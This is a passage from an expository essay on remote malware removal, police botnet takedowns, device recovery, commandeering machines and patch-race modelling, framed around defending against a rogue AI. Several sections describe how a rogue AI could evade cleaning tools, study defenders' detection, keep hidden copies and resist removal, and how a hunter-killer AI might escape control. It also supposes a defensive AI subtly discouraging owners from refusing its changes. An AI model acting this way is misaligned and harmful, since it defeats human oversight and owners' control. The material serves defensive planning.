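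The AI's main difficulty is knowing what a setting is for. An open remote-login service on the translator's laptop may be a forgotten default, or it may be how her brother fixes her computer. Records of past activity help, but a program that an accountant runs once a year may not appear in the 90 days that Microsoft's vulnerability shielding examines. If the AI can't tell whether anyone needs a feature, it should ask first, unless the attack is already under way and the change is easy to reverse.

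Mistakes will also be harder to trace if an AI picks different settings for each machine, because it could cause a fault that no other owner has seen. Microsoft's engineers write one Exchange mitigation for everybody and publish instructions for removing it, so administrators with the same fault can help each other. An AI might also make dozens of small changes a week, each easy to justify, until the computer no longer does what its owner bought it for. The AI should therefore keep one readable list of its changes and remove each restriction when the patch arrives.

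The Windows 10 campaign also suggests that the vendor should not let a defensive AI change the screen where owners can refuse, or the setting that records their answer. Microsoft had a target for the number of devices running Windows 10, and it made refusing the upgrade difficult. An AI whose developers reward it for the share of machines it protects would have a similar incentive, and might find subtler ways to discourage refusal than a misleading close button.

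## Can infected machines be cleaned remotely and taken back from an intruder?

Patching a computer doesn't remove an intruder already inside it. Somebody has to delete the intruder's software, and Microsoft has done this remotely on its customers' PCs since January 2005, when it released its Malicious Software Removal Tool. It was still updating the tool in August 2026, according to Microsoft's *Windows Malicious Software Removal Tool 64-bit* (2026).

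Microsoft's Malicious Software Removal Tool comes through Windows Update, generally on the second Tuesday of the month, and runs without showing anything on the screen. It checks the PC for specific malware families, which Microsoft chooses by how common they are and how much damage they can do. If the tool finds one, it removes the malware and tries to reverse the changes the malware made. The next time an administrator logs in, a balloon notification reports the detection. If the malware has infected the owner's files, the tool asks before cleaning them, because some of the data may be lost.

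Microsoft says the tool removes only a small subset of malware, and only programs that are running at the time, so it can't replace an antivirus program. After a detection, it sends Microsoft only the name of the malware, the result of the removal, some technical details of the PC, a random identifier, and a hash of each deleted file's name and location. It asks the owner before sending anything more.

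Few people object when vendors remove malware remotely, since hardly anyone wants it on their PC. Vendors have had more trouble when they removed software that people sometimes install on purpose.

### Tor and Zoom

In August 2013, the number of people using Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom, seemed to jump from about 1 million to 5.5 million. Most of the newcomers were PCs infected with Sefnit, malware that mined bitcoin for its operators, according to O'Neill's *Microsoft's secret battle against the Tor botnet*. Sefnit had installed Tor on these PCs to receive commands secretly.

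Deleting Sefnit left Tor running. This copy of Tor didn't update itself, and Microsoft feared that attackers would eventually find a serious flaw in it and use that flaw to reinfect the PCs. On 27 October, according to Threatpost, Microsoft changed the detection data for its security products so that they also removed the leftover Tor service. The removal tool began doing the same on 12 November, according to Microsoft's announcement as quoted on Slashdot (2014).

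Microsoft had to avoid breaking Tor for people who had installed it themselves. Its security team asked Tor's developers whether an ordinary user would set Tor up as a Windows service in the folders that Sefnit used. The developers thought this very unlikely, so Microsoft could recognise Sefnit's copies by that setup. A spokesman later said that Microsoft had removed only the service and left Tor's files in place.

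In two months, Microsoft cleaned about half of the more than four million PCs infected with the Sefnit Trojan, according to Help Net Security's *Sefnit Trojan endangers users even after removal*. Many of the rest probably weren't running Microsoft's security software.

Microsoft explained the Tor removal publicly only in January 2014, shortly after O'Neill had asked about it. Jacob Appelbaum, a Tor developer, had already told a hackers' congress that being able to do this was "a lot of power" and that people who wanted anonymity should avoid Windows. Andrew Lewman, Tor's executive director, was less worried because he assumed that Microsoft had used an antivirus program that people choose to install. His argument is weaker for the removal tool, which arrives by default with Windows updates. But Lewman also said that users mostly agree to let Microsoft keep Windows secure, and most would probably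 expect that to include cleaning up after malware.

Apple went further in July 2019. The video-conferencing program Zoom had installed a hidden web server on Macs. The server stayed behind when people uninstalled Zoom and could reinstall the program if they visited a web page. The researcher Jonathan Leitschuh had also found a flaw in Zoom that let an attacker turn on a Mac's camera. Zoom released an update on 9 July that deleted the server, but Apple doubted that this would protect people who hadn't updated or had already removed Zoom, according to Sophos' *Apple quietly removes Zoom's hidden web server from Macs* (2019). The next day Apple sent out a new version of its malware removal tool, which deleted the server automatically.

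About 4 million people used Zoom on a Mac, according to Threatpost's *Apple Issues Silent Update Removing Zoom's Hidden Server*. This is not a count of the Macs that Apple cleaned, because some users had already installed Zoom's own fix and some Macs still had the server long after their owners stopped using Zoom.

Apple told a TechCrunch reporter about the update and then shared his article on Twitter, but didn't notify owners directly. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2019), a column on a specialist Mac site, complained that users couldn't tell whether they had to restart before the tool would work. Some users found the server still there after the update. The columnist couldn't recall Apple deleting another company's legitimate software before and expected the precedent to be controversial, but still thought Apple had acted in its users' interests.

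Apple's update seems fair, particularly for people who had uninstalled Zoom, because it completed a removal they had already chosen. Zoom also helped Apple test the update, so the two companies weren't in conflict over the owners' machines.

A rogue AI could use ordinary programs much as Sefnit used Tor. A defender would then have to tell the AI's copy of a program from one the owner wanted. Microsoft could do this because Sefnit installed Tor in a place where almost no person would. If the AI installed the program in the usual folder with the usual settings, the defender might have to ask the owner.

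### Why the police need a judge

Microsoft and Apple acted under terms that the owners had accepted. The police have no such agreement with the owners of infected computers, and under the US Constitution they generally need consent or a warrant to search private property. The FBI relied on both against Snake, malware used by a Russian espionage group. During the investigation, some owners let agents examine their machines in person. To disable Snake remotely, the FBI asked a judge for a warrant, according to its affidavit, which the Justice Department published.

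Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure sets out which judges can issue such warrants. A federal magistrate judge can normally authorise searches only within one district, and the country has 94 of them. This is awkward when a botnet has machines in most of them. Since December 2016, a judge in any district where activities related to the crime may have occurred can authorise a remote search of computers elsewhere, in two situations:

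- Somebody has used technical means to conceal where the computers or their data are. Tor does this, for example.
- The crime is damage to computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the damaged computers are in five or more districts.

The FBI relied on the provision about damaged computers for Snake. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* shows that the FBI used it again for home routers infected with malware called KV Botnet. The rule covers searching computers and seizing or copying data. It doesn't mention repairing anything, but judges have approved warrants to delete malware. Officers must make reasonable efforts to give the owner a copy of the warrant, though a judge can allow a delay.

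In TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers*, Andrew Crocker of the EFF said Congress should not have allowed this loosening of the rules. He objected that the government could enter thousands of innocent people's computers without telling them first. He accepted that this operation was narrow and its result beneficial, but he found it "deeply disturbing" that a court would let agents into a computer based on the government's view of what was good for its owner.

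Vendors also act on their own view of what is good for owners. Owners can turn off a vendor's updates or buy another product, but they can't opt out of a warrant. The FBI, though, has to persuade a judge beforehand and usually publishes its reasons later. No judge reviewed the removal of Tor or of Zoom's server, and Apple could send out its update within a day of Zoom's.

### What the police changed

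PlugX, the malware in the case Crocker discussed, spread through USB sticks. Hackers paid by the Chinese government used a version of it to steal files. Each infected PC contacted a server whose address was written into the malware. The French security company Sekoia found the server in September 2023, and French police had taken control of it by July 2024, according to Courthouse News.

PlugX included a command that made it delete itself. The FBI tested the command to check that it did nothing else, and in August 2024 obtained the first of nine warrants to use it on American computers. When an infected PC contacted the server, the server sent back the command, which made PlugX delete the files it had created, stop running and remove itself. Owners learned of this only afterwards. The FBI had argued in its affidavit that early publicity might lead the hackers to change the malware on PCs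 not yet cleaned.

The FBI changed more in Operation Masquerade, which the Justice Department announced in April 2026. Russian military intelligence had altered home and office routers so that people who typed a website's name could reach an impostor site instead. The FBI got into the routers the same way the intruders had, according to iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies*. It collected evidence, restored the correct settings and blocked that way in. The same report mentions a similar operation in 2021 to remove *web shells* from Microsoft Exchange servers. Web shells are small programs that let an intruder control a server remotely.

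Two other operations in 2026 dealt mainly with hacked websites that infected their visitors. In June, police acted against the SocGholish malware, according to The Brussels Times' *€41m crypto frozen in operation targeting 'cybercrime-as-a-service' networks* (2026). In November, American authorities removed Gootloader, which had given ransomware gangs access to victims' computers, according to the Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026).

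| Operation | Machines cleaned | What the authorities did | How owners heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlugX, August 2024 to January 2025 | About 4,258 in the United States | Told the malware to delete itself | Afterwards, through internet providers |
| Masquerade, April 2026 | Thousands, according to iTnews; no official count | Reset the routers' settings and blocked the intruders' way in | Through internet providers |
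| SocGholish, June 2026 | 14,971 websites | Cleaned the sites; Dutch police also removed vulnerabilities | Dutch police notified owners |
| Gootloader, November 2026 | Over 100 servers | Removed the malware and seized web addresses | Through internet providers and response teams, with help from the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation |

Vendors have cleaned machines on a larger scale than the police. Microsoft removed the Tor service from about two million PCs in two months, whereas cleaning a few thousand under the PlugX warrants took about five months. The gap is partly due to the Sefnit malware having infected far more machines, so these figures are weak evidence of how fast the police could go if they had to. But the police must first find a way to reach an infected machine, while a vendor's tool is already installed on it.

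With the largest botnets, the authorities often cut off the operator without cleaning the infected machines. In March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany dismantled the infrastructure behind four botnets that had taken over more than three million routers, cameras and similar devices, according to Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026). Taking away the operator's servers does not by itself remove the malware from the devices. In August CrowdStrike, the security company behind Falcon, helped cut off more than 15,000 machines infected with Sality, a botnet dating from 2003, according to its *Peer Pressure* (2026). The infected machines kept lists of one another's addresses and used them to pass orders along. CrowdStrike manipulated those lists so that the operator could no longer reach the machines, but the owners still had to remove Sality.

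Deleting malware also doesn't stop it from getting back in the same way. A PC cleaned of PlugX could be reinfected by another infected USB stick, and the FBI advised owners to run antivirus software and install updates. Most of the routers in Operation Masquerade were unpatched or so old that their makers no longer supported them. Owners can undo the FBI's changes by resetting the router, which rightly leaves them in control. But a reset may also let Russian intelligence back in, and people who reset a router to fix a bad connection are unlikely to consider that.

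The police have sometimes let the vendor attempt a repair first. In 2022, after Russian hackers infected WatchGuard firewalls, the company gave its customers tools to find and remove the malware. The FBI's court-approved operation came later, according to the Justice Department. This order seems right when there is time for it, since owners who use the tools have agreed to the cleaning and know it happened.

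### An intruder who closes the door

PlugX was easy to remove remotely because it accepted commands from whoever controlled one server and had a built-in self-delete function. A more careful intruder would make the malware check a signature on every command, as Windows checks Microsoft's signature on an update, so defenders who took over the server could do much less.

The intruder can also patch the hole he came through. *White worms don't work* (Weaver and Ellis, 2006) described this as standard procedure. A hijacked computer is valuable, and the attacker doesn't want a rival to take it. Attackers reportedly even patched holes they hadn't used. They could patch faster than a company's own staff, who would first have to check that a patch didn't break anything the company needed. For example, a worm called Welchia removed a rival worm, Blaster, and installed the patch that would have kept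 Blaster out. Some people called Welchia a white worm, but it also opened a back door for its own author.

An intruder can defeat most attempts to break in and rescue a machine by closing the holes the defender knows about. A white worm, a defensive program that hunts the intruder from one computer to the next, usually needs such a hole to enter. Weaver and Ellis concluded that a white worm can't reliably displace an intruder unless its author knows another flaw, the intruder's own software has one, or the intruder doesn't care about being displaced. In their simulation, a white worm also did badly when competing with an intruder for machines that neither had yet taken.

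A vendor doesn't need a security hole to reach a machine, but Weaver and Ellis applied the same conclusion to patch management, their term for a company's system for sending updates to its own computers. Malware that takes over a machine commonly disables antivirus and other defensive programs. When that happens, the vendor still has permission to send an update, but nothing on the machine will install it.

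Microsoft (2013) faced this problem with ZeroAccess, malware that disabled security features on infected PCs and blocked attempts to remove it. Microsoft and the police disrupted the botnet, but Microsoft then had to direct owners to instructions for cleaning their PCs.

A cleaning tool depends on the operating system it is trying to clean. To find malware, it uses the kernel's lists of running programs and files on the disk. An intruder who controls the kernel can remove their own programs from those lists. Malware that hides this way is called a *rootkit*. The tool may then find nothing and report to the vendor that the machine is healthy.

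### Starting from something the intruder doesn't control

Recovery therefore has to begin outside the infected system. If an intruder has gained control of the kernel on an accountant's laptop, her employer should first disconnect it from the network, preferably at the office router because the intruder may have disabled the security agent that would normally isolate it. Isolation doesn't remove the malware, but it stops the intruder from sending the laptop new commands or using it to reach other machines.

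She can then start the laptop from a USB stick prepared on a clean computer. The infected copy of Windows stays on the disk, but none of its programs are running, so they can't conceal themselves or block their removal. Microsoft's Defender Offline scanner works on this principle. A scan can still miss a malicious program that nobody has seen before, so after a serious intrusion it is safer to erase the disk and reinstall Windows. The accountant then restores her documents from a backup, but not her old programs, and installs the missing patches before reconnecting. Even this can fail if the intruder has altered the laptop's firmware, which runs before anything on the disk or the USB stick.

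*Remote attestation* lets her employer check the result from a distance. Many PCs contain a security chip called a TPM. As the laptop starts, each piece of startup software computes a hash of the next piece and sends it to the chip before letting that piece run. The chip combines this hash with the value it already holds:

*new value = hash(old value, hash of the next piece)*

Changing any piece changes the final value, and software can't directly write a different value into the chip. The employer's server sends the laptop a random number, and the chip signs that number and the final value together, using a key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an answer the laptop sent while it was clean. If the final value matches an expected value, the laptop started with the right software.

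Attestation does not detect an intruder who exploits a flaw in a genuine program after startup, because the value stays the same. Each legitimate update to the startup software also changes the value, so someone has to maintain a list of good values. Weaver and Ellis recommended an earlier kind of attestation, which kept computers off a company's network unless they ran the required security software, but they assumed that nobody had already compromised those computers.

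The accountant also needs new passwords. In the attacks that prompted Operation Masquerade, the Russians collected passwords and *tokens*, the pieces of data that keep a person logged in to a website. Someone with a stolen token can use the account without knowing the password, so her employer must also cancel her open sessions. She and her employer should make these changes from a clean machine, because the intruder may read a new password as she types it on the infected laptop.

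A vendor can take some steps remotely, such as cancelling sessions for its own online services or refusing to serve a machine that fails attestation. It can also send a command to erase a laptop, but an intruder who controls the kernel may block it. Many company servers have a separate management chip that can reinstall the operating system without relying on the installed copy. Most ordinary laptops don't, so someone has to reinstall them in person from a USB stick. Delta's staff had to reset machines by hand after the CrowdStrike outage, even though no intruder was involved.

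### When the intruder is an AI

Human intruders already react to being removed. In 2024, while the FBI was sending disabling commands to a Chinese-run botnet of more than 200,000 devices, somebody flooded the FBI's systems with traffic. The flood didn't stop the operation, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*. The same year, while the FBI was locking Russian intelligence out of a set of routers, it temporarily collected data on the routers' traffic to detect any attempt to interfere, according to the Justice Department.

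The PlugX operation could run for months because the hackers didn't change their malware in time. A rogue AI could react much faster. If it noticed that one of its programs had disappeared from a few hundred PCs, it could work out how the defender recognised that program and replace it on every other machine within minutes.

Vendors normally send an update to a small group of machines first to see whether it breaks anything, but doing this with a cleaning tool would also show the AI what the tool does. The vendor would therefore have to clean most machines at once, and a faulty CrowdStrike update released that way crashed millions of computers in 2024. Testing the tool on the vendor's own machines first would help. The vendor could also distribute the tool quietly in stages without activating it, then activate it everywhere at once. But the AI might find and study the inactive tool on a machine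 it already controlled.

Defenders can act simultaneously against a limited target. In May 2026 CrowdStrike, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation disrupted Glassworm, a botnet aimed at software developers, by attacking all four of its command channels at once, according to CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026). The channels included Google Calendar and a blockchain. TechRadar quoted CrowdStrike as saying that the operators could have rebuilt quickly if even one channel had survived. Glassworm's infected machines depended on those channels for new instructions. A rogue AI might not need any channel if it could leave behind programs that make their own decisions.

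Recovery is harder when the AI has copies on other servers. Removing it from one server doesn't affect those copies, which may still hold passwords, tokens and detailed knowledge of the network. The number of captured machines falls only while defenders recover them faster than the AI takes new ones or retakes old ones. A company that cleans its laptops one at a time, and reconnects each as soon as it is ready, could go on cleaning them indefinitely. It would do better to disconnect all of them, reinstall their software, change every password, and only then reconnect them.

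The AI could also evade the kind of tool that Microsoft sends out each month, which removes common malware that is running during its scan. To do so, the AI could write a different program for each PC or keep a spare copy switched off. Detection based on behaviour might work better, but some of the captured PCs would be running the vendor's own security product, and the AI could use them to test which behaviour triggers an alarm.

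The AI's hardware needs may favour the defender. The most capable models need far more memory and processing power than a normal PC has, so most captured home computers would probably be used for relaying traffic, storage or monitoring rather than to hold a full copy of the AI. The most important copies would be on powerful servers, many of them in data centres with professional staff and hardware that can reinstall a machine without relying on its operating system. Recovering those servers first would weaken the AI more than cleaning the same number of home PCs, unless smaller models were good enough for its purposes.

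For everyone else, much depends on what the vendor did before the intrusion. A vendor can use ordinary updates to turn on attestation, record what a healthy machine looks like, and help the owner keep a backup and a recovery disk that the PC can't alter. These also help after a disk failure, so owners have a reason to accept them even if no rogue AI ever attacks.

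## May a defender use other people's machines to keep a rogue AI out?

A computer that a vendor has hardened or cleaned goes back to working for its owner, whereas a commandeered one works for somebody else. A defender fighting a rogue AI might want to commandeer machines for three reasons: the AI can't use a processor that is already busy, a machine close to an attack can detect it early, and many machines together could supply computing power for the defence.

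### Occupying a machine and protecting it

A defender probably gains little by keeping processors busy to use up the "free energy" that a rogue AI would otherwise exploit. Suppose a family's desktop sits idle all night with every patch installed. If the rogue AI can't break in, it can't use the processor, and the extra work only raises the family's electricity bill. If the AI can break in, it will probably gain enough control to stop the defender's program and take the processor anyway, so the defender still has to keep it out.

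Early detection is more useful, but most of it doesn't require commandeering anyone's machine. A security agent that reports an attack on a laptop protects the laptop's owner and warns everyone else, so the owner's consent probably covers it. A defender might also want to run decoys, which are programs that imitate a vulnerable server to attract attackers. A decoy on a family's home connection may fool an intruder who has learned to avoid the addresses of security companies, but it would also draw attackers to the family's network for the benefit of strangers.

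A defender probably doesn't need home PCs for extra computing power, since they can't run the most capable AI models and vendors such as Microsoft and Google own huge data centres. The PCs' internet connections might be more useful. If a rogue AI knocked out a vendor's download servers, PCs that already had a patch could pass it on to others.

### From volunteers to a hidden miner

Some companies and research projects already use other people's machines. Folding@home, a volunteer computing project, asks people to install a program that simulates proteins for medical research. The program's only purpose is to lend processing power, so anyone who installs it knows what they are giving. Volunteers pay for the electricity, though the researchers gain most of the benefit.

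Windows Delivery Optimization takes a smaller contribution from PC owners, but with much weaker consent. It lets a PC send pieces of updates to other PCs, on the same network or, depending on the settings, over the internet. Microsoft saves server capacity, and other owners may get their patches sooner. Owners can turn this off, but those who have never opened the settings page have hardly agreed to it. The arrangement is still fairly easy to defend, because owners also receive updates this way and the burden is small unless their connection is slow or billed by the gigabyte.

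In July 2021 Norton began offering Norton Crypto, which mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum on the PCs of people who had bought its Norton 360 antivirus package. Norton took 15% of what the machines earned and customers kept the rest, according to Krebs on Security (2022). Customers had to opt in before any mining started. But Norton didn't make clear during setup that it was installing the mining program, according to The Verge, as quoted in Slashdot's *Norton 360 Criticized For Installing a Cryptominer*. Norton's online FAQ didn't originally mention that the feature was opt-in, according to an archived copy cited in Techdirt's *Norton 360 Now Comes With Crypto Mining Capabilities And Sketchy Removal Process* (2022).

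Few people noticed the miner until January 2022, when the writer Cory Doctorow tweeted that it would run by default. This was wrong, but many customers were angry anyway. To remove it, they had to turn off Norton's protection against tampering by malware, then delete a file by hand. A commenter on the blog Schneier on Security (2022) didn't expect Norton to mine without permission, but pointed out that a routine update could now turn the miner on. The commenter added that a few days earlier they wouldn't have expected an antivirus product to install a miner at all.

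E-Sports Entertainment (ESEA), the gaming company that settled with New Jersey in 2013, didn't ask its customers' permission to use their machines. They paid $6.95 a month for access to game servers that used its anti-cheating software. According to the New Jersey Attorney General's *Complaint* (2013), an employee used that software to mine bitcoin on customers' graphics processors from 12 to 30 April. The code tracked the mouse and mined only when the player was away. The state alleged that a co-founder let the employee develop the code on company time, and that the employee sold the bitcoins and kept the money. It also accused ESEA of monitoring which programs customers ran even when its own software was off.

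A player exposed the miner on 1 May in a forum thread titled "WARNING YOU ARE BEING MINED", according to GameSpot's *E-Sports Entertainment agrees on settlement with the state of New Jersey*. Many affected players reported burnt-out graphics cards, according to Dot Esports. The state put the proceeds at $3,500, according to the Washington Examiner's *N.J. AG reaches $1 million settlement with gaming company* (2013). That is about 25 cents per affected computer. ESEA had to pay $325,000 of the $1 million settlement unconditionally. The company denied the allegations, and its co-founder told PCGamesN that the state had deeply misunderstood the case.

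The settlement required ESEA to get explicit authorisation and give clear and conspicuous notice before putting any code on a person's computer. The rule has no exception for good causes, so secretly installing a program to search for a rogue AI would also have broken it.

### Digital vermin and hunter-killer AI

The most detailed proposal for fighting a rogue AI on other people's machines comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice about an AI that has spread around the world and threatens imminent catastrophe. Two options are to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground, and to shut down the internet. The third is to release AI tools, meaning narrow models with little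 or no ability to act on goals of their own.

One such tool, *digital vermin*, would copy itself from machine to machine and waste their processing power so that the rogue AI couldn't use it. It would need advanced hacking abilities to get into new systems, and would have to modify itself quickly enough to survive the rogue AI's countermeasures. Ideally it would have a kill switch, but Vermeer treats this as optional because the rogue AI might discover and use it, and because stopping the AI might matter more than recovering afterwards. Without one, owners might be left with vermin that nobody could remove.

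The vermin would also slow down the owner's own programs. When several programs compete for one processor core at equal priority, the operating system gives each of them roughly the same share of its time. If the rogue AI runs one program alongside *n* vermin, it gets about 1/(*n* + 1) of the core, so nine vermin would cut its share to about a tenth. But they would slow a hospital's booking system on the same core just as much, and a rogue AI that controlled the kernel could give its own program priority.

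A *hunter-killer AI* would instead search for the rogue AI on each system and remove it. It would need the same hacking abilities, enough skill to defeat an opponent that adapts, and some assurance that it would stay under human control. Vermeer suspects that nobody could achieve both that skill and that assurance, since an AI held back by guardrails may lose to one without any. The hunter-killer would have one large advantage, because its operators could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to fight for each machine.

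The vermin and the hunter-killer would both have to break into other people's machines. Vermeer thinks this is realistic because the rogue AI would presumably have shown that such hacking is possible. For the vermin, he also assumes that the rogue AI hasn't secured its captured machines against them. That is a strong assumption, because Weaver and Ellis found that human intruders routinely secure the machines they capture. A working update channel would solve only the problem of entry, and a vendor's hunter-killer could still escape control or lose to the rogue AI.

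Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable. He thinks AI tools have a better chance than the other two, but calls them highly speculative. He recommends planning with partners before a crisis and, above all, preventing one. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, so his pessimism applies only to drastic global action.

RAND has also asked officials and analysts to rehearse such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. One week later in the game, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

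The players wanted to counterattack but didn't know how. They discussed options ranging from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic weapons. They also wanted to work with manufacturers to shut down dangerous machines, though participants in two of the runs worried that putting shutdown switches in many products could threaten security and civil rights. Some thought civilians might help by destroying machines that could pose a risk, but others replied that vigilantes might wreck equipment the country needed. They thought some measures were worth taking no matter who was behind the attack, including hardening critical systems and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

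Smith and colleagues report no proposal to take over private computers for their processing power. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because the exercise lasted two hours and nobody offered the players that option. But it suggests that people who imagine themselves in charge of such a crisis think first of disconnecting and protecting machines.

### Breaking into the cabin

The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into a locked cabin, eats the absent owner's food and burns his furniture to keep warm. Almost everyone thinks the hiker may do this and should pay for it afterwards. American courts have reasoned similarly. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the ship damaged the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that the crew had acted prudently but still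 made the shipowner pay for the damage.

A defender could make the same argument. Suppose a rogue AI is attacking a city's water supply, and a security company can stop it only by using a customer's idle servers for two hours. Nobody answers the phone at the customer's office. Using the servers costs the customer a little electricity, which the company will repay, and people may die otherwise. A customer who objected would seem unreasonable.

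Under necessity, whoever claims to face the emergency decides whether to use someone else's property. *Requisition* instead gives that decision to somebody accountable. It lets a government take private property for public use under powers set by law. Governments have requisitioned ships, buildings and vehicles in wartime, and a legislature could extend this to computers. It could specify who may declare an emergency, which machines the government may use and how much it must pay.

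Owners may not be paid even if a court rules that they are entitled to compensation. In 1942 British forces destroyed the Burmah Oil Company's installations in Burma to keep the advancing Japanese army from using them, much as a defender might deny computers to a rogue AI. In 1964 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the company was entitled to compensation, but Parliament retroactively abolished that right with the War Damage Act 1965. People asked to rely on compensation after an AI emergency might reasonably want the money set aside beforehand.

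### A cabin with a billion owners

The hiker needs one cabin until the storm passes, but a rogue AI might remain a threat for years, and a defender can always use more computing power. The argument from necessity therefore has no obvious stopping point. If it justifies borrowing an idle desktop tonight, it may also justify borrowing a phone next week and a car's computer after that. The starting point is also unclear, since according to RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, there are no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI should trigger an emergency response.

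Commandeering also looks like an attack. The owner of a commandeered PC would find an unfamiliar program using the processor and contacting strangers' machines, as a botnet does. Another company's security agent might delete the program, and the owner's IT staff might hunt the defender instead of the intruder. If owners learned to tolerate such programs, a rogue AI could disguise its own programs as part of the defence. Confusion could be worse across borders. The players in RAND's exercise favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. If an American company commandeered a Chinese ministry's computers, the ministry would have to make a similar judgement quickly.

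The most practical objection is that owners would lose trust in updates. Some Windows users turned off updates after Microsoft pushed them towards Windows 10, and the Norton affair made people suspicious of a program that wasn't running. If a vendor commandeered a billion PCs and just 2% of the owners (an invented figure) responded by switching updates off, 20 million machines would stop getting patches, more than the Conficker worm infected at its peak. The defender would gain little in return, since patching a machine already keeps the rogue AI out.

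These objections seem decisive against a vendor that commandeers home computers on its own authority, but they are weaker against a government that requisitions a few large data centres under an existing law. The operators are easy to contact and can measure their losses, and a few thousand of their servers may be more useful to a defender than a million family PCs. Necessity might still excuse a company in a case as extreme as the water supply example. But a company can't plan to rely on that excuse, because it could use the planning time to ask for permission.

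### A reserve that owners join

A vendor could ask owners in advance to join a defence reserve, a pool of machines available in an emergency. Folding@home suggests that some people would agree. The failures of Norton and ESEA, together with the six tests for judging a change to somebody's machine, suggest roughly these terms:

1. **A separate request.** The vendor asks on its own screen, with "no" as the default. Owners who refuse keep all their ordinary protection.
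2. **No dormant software.** The vendor installs the reserve program only after the owner joins, and removes it completely when they leave.
3. **Named tasks.** Owners choose among specific jobs, such as passing on patches, running a decoy or analysing files. The program never reads their documents or attacks anyone else's machine.
4. **An outside trigger.** A public body activates the reserve for a fixed period, and the vendor can't extend it alone.
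5. **Limits and payment.** The owner caps processor use, data and hours, and the vendor pays for electricity and any damage.
6. **A visible switch.** The machine shows when it is working for the reserve, and the owner can stop it immediately.
7. **Independent audits.** ESEA's settlement required a privacy and security audit after 90 days and then every two years for ten years. A reserve needs at least that much, and the auditors should publish what they find.

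The person who joins must also have the right to lend the machine. An employee can't enrol an office laptop, and a parent who enrols the family PC should tell the teenager who also uses it.

Paying an owner for the electricity need not be expensive. A desktop that draws an extra 200 watts for eight hours a night uses 1.6 kilowatt-hours, which costs 24 cents at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $7 a month. For a million desktops, however, the bill would be about $7 million a month, and a vendor might get more useful computing by spending that money on rented servers.

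Home volunteers would therefore be most useful for things that a data centre can't easily provide, such as convincing decoys and a way to distribute patches when the vendor's own servers are down. The vendor or the government would do better to get computing power by signing contracts beforehand with data-centre operators, who have lawyers to read the terms and engineers who can disconnect the defender if it misbehaves.

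## How fast must patches spread to beat an automated attacker?

A patch protects a computer only if it arrives before the intruder does. If the intruder is an AI that spreads by itself, every machine it captures can attack others, so the danger grows while the vendor is still sending out the fix. Two equations from epidemiology can be used to estimate roughly how fast the vendor must distribute the patch.

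### The race in two equations

A simple model has a large number of computers with the same flaw. At any moment, a share *s* of them is vulnerable but clean, a share *i* is infected, and the rest are patched. The infection rate *b* is the number of machines that one infected machine would capture per day if all its targets were vulnerable. The vendor patches each vulnerable, clean machine at a rate *m*, so the average wait for a patch is 1/*m*, or ten days when *m* is 0.1 per day.

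Infected machines pick their targets at random, and an attempt succeeds only against a vulnerable one. The shares therefore change as follows:

*ds/dt = −b s i − m s*

*di/dt = b s i*

Clean machines leave the vulnerable group by being infected (*b s i*) or patched (*m s*). The infected share can only grow, because a patch in this model doesn't remove an intruder. This assumption is pessimistic, but intruders often patch the hole they came through, as a Windows worm did in late 2008, according to Virus Bulletin's *Worm targets MS08-067 vulnerability* (2008).

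To find the final infected share, *I*, first add the two equations. The infections cancel, which leaves *d(s + i)/dt = −m s*. Then divide the second equation by *i*. The left side becomes the rate of change of ln *i*, the natural logarithm of *i*, so *b s = d(ln i)/dt*. Substituting this into the sum gives

*d(s + i)/dt = −(m/b) × d(ln i)/dt*

This means that the quantity *s + i + (m/b) ln i* stays the same throughout the race. At the start it equals *s₀ + i₀ + (m/b) ln i₀*, where the small zeros mark the starting shares. At the end every machine is either patched or infected, so *s* is zero and the quantity equals *I + (m/b) ln I*. Setting the two equal gives

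*I + (m/b) ln(I/i₀) = s₀ + i₀*

If nearly every machine is vulnerable at the start, the right side is about 1. While *I* is small, the first term on the left hardly matters, and the equation reduces to

*I ≈ i₀ × e^(b/m)*

where *e* is about 2.718. The ratio *b/m* has a simple meaning. It is the number of times the infection would double, at its initial speed, while the vendor patches half of the machines. Because it is an exponent, a vendor that takes twice as long doesn't lose twice as many machines. It squares the number by which the original infection multiplies.

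### From ratios to days and seconds

The time a given ratio allows for patching depends on how fast the worm spreads. In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 machines, and the number doubled about every 37 minutes. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that Slammer, which appeared on 25 January 2003, doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. The table assumes that an intruder holds one machine in a million when patching starts. It gives the final infected share from the full equation, and the average wait for a patch that would produce it.

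| Ratio *b/m* | Final infected share | Average wait, doubling daily | Average wait, doubling every 37 minutes | Average wait, doubling every 8.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.015% | 7 days | 4.4 hours | 1 minute |
| 10 | 1.8% | 14 days | 8.9 hours | 2 minutes |
| 20 | 36% | 29 days | 18 hours | 4 minutes |

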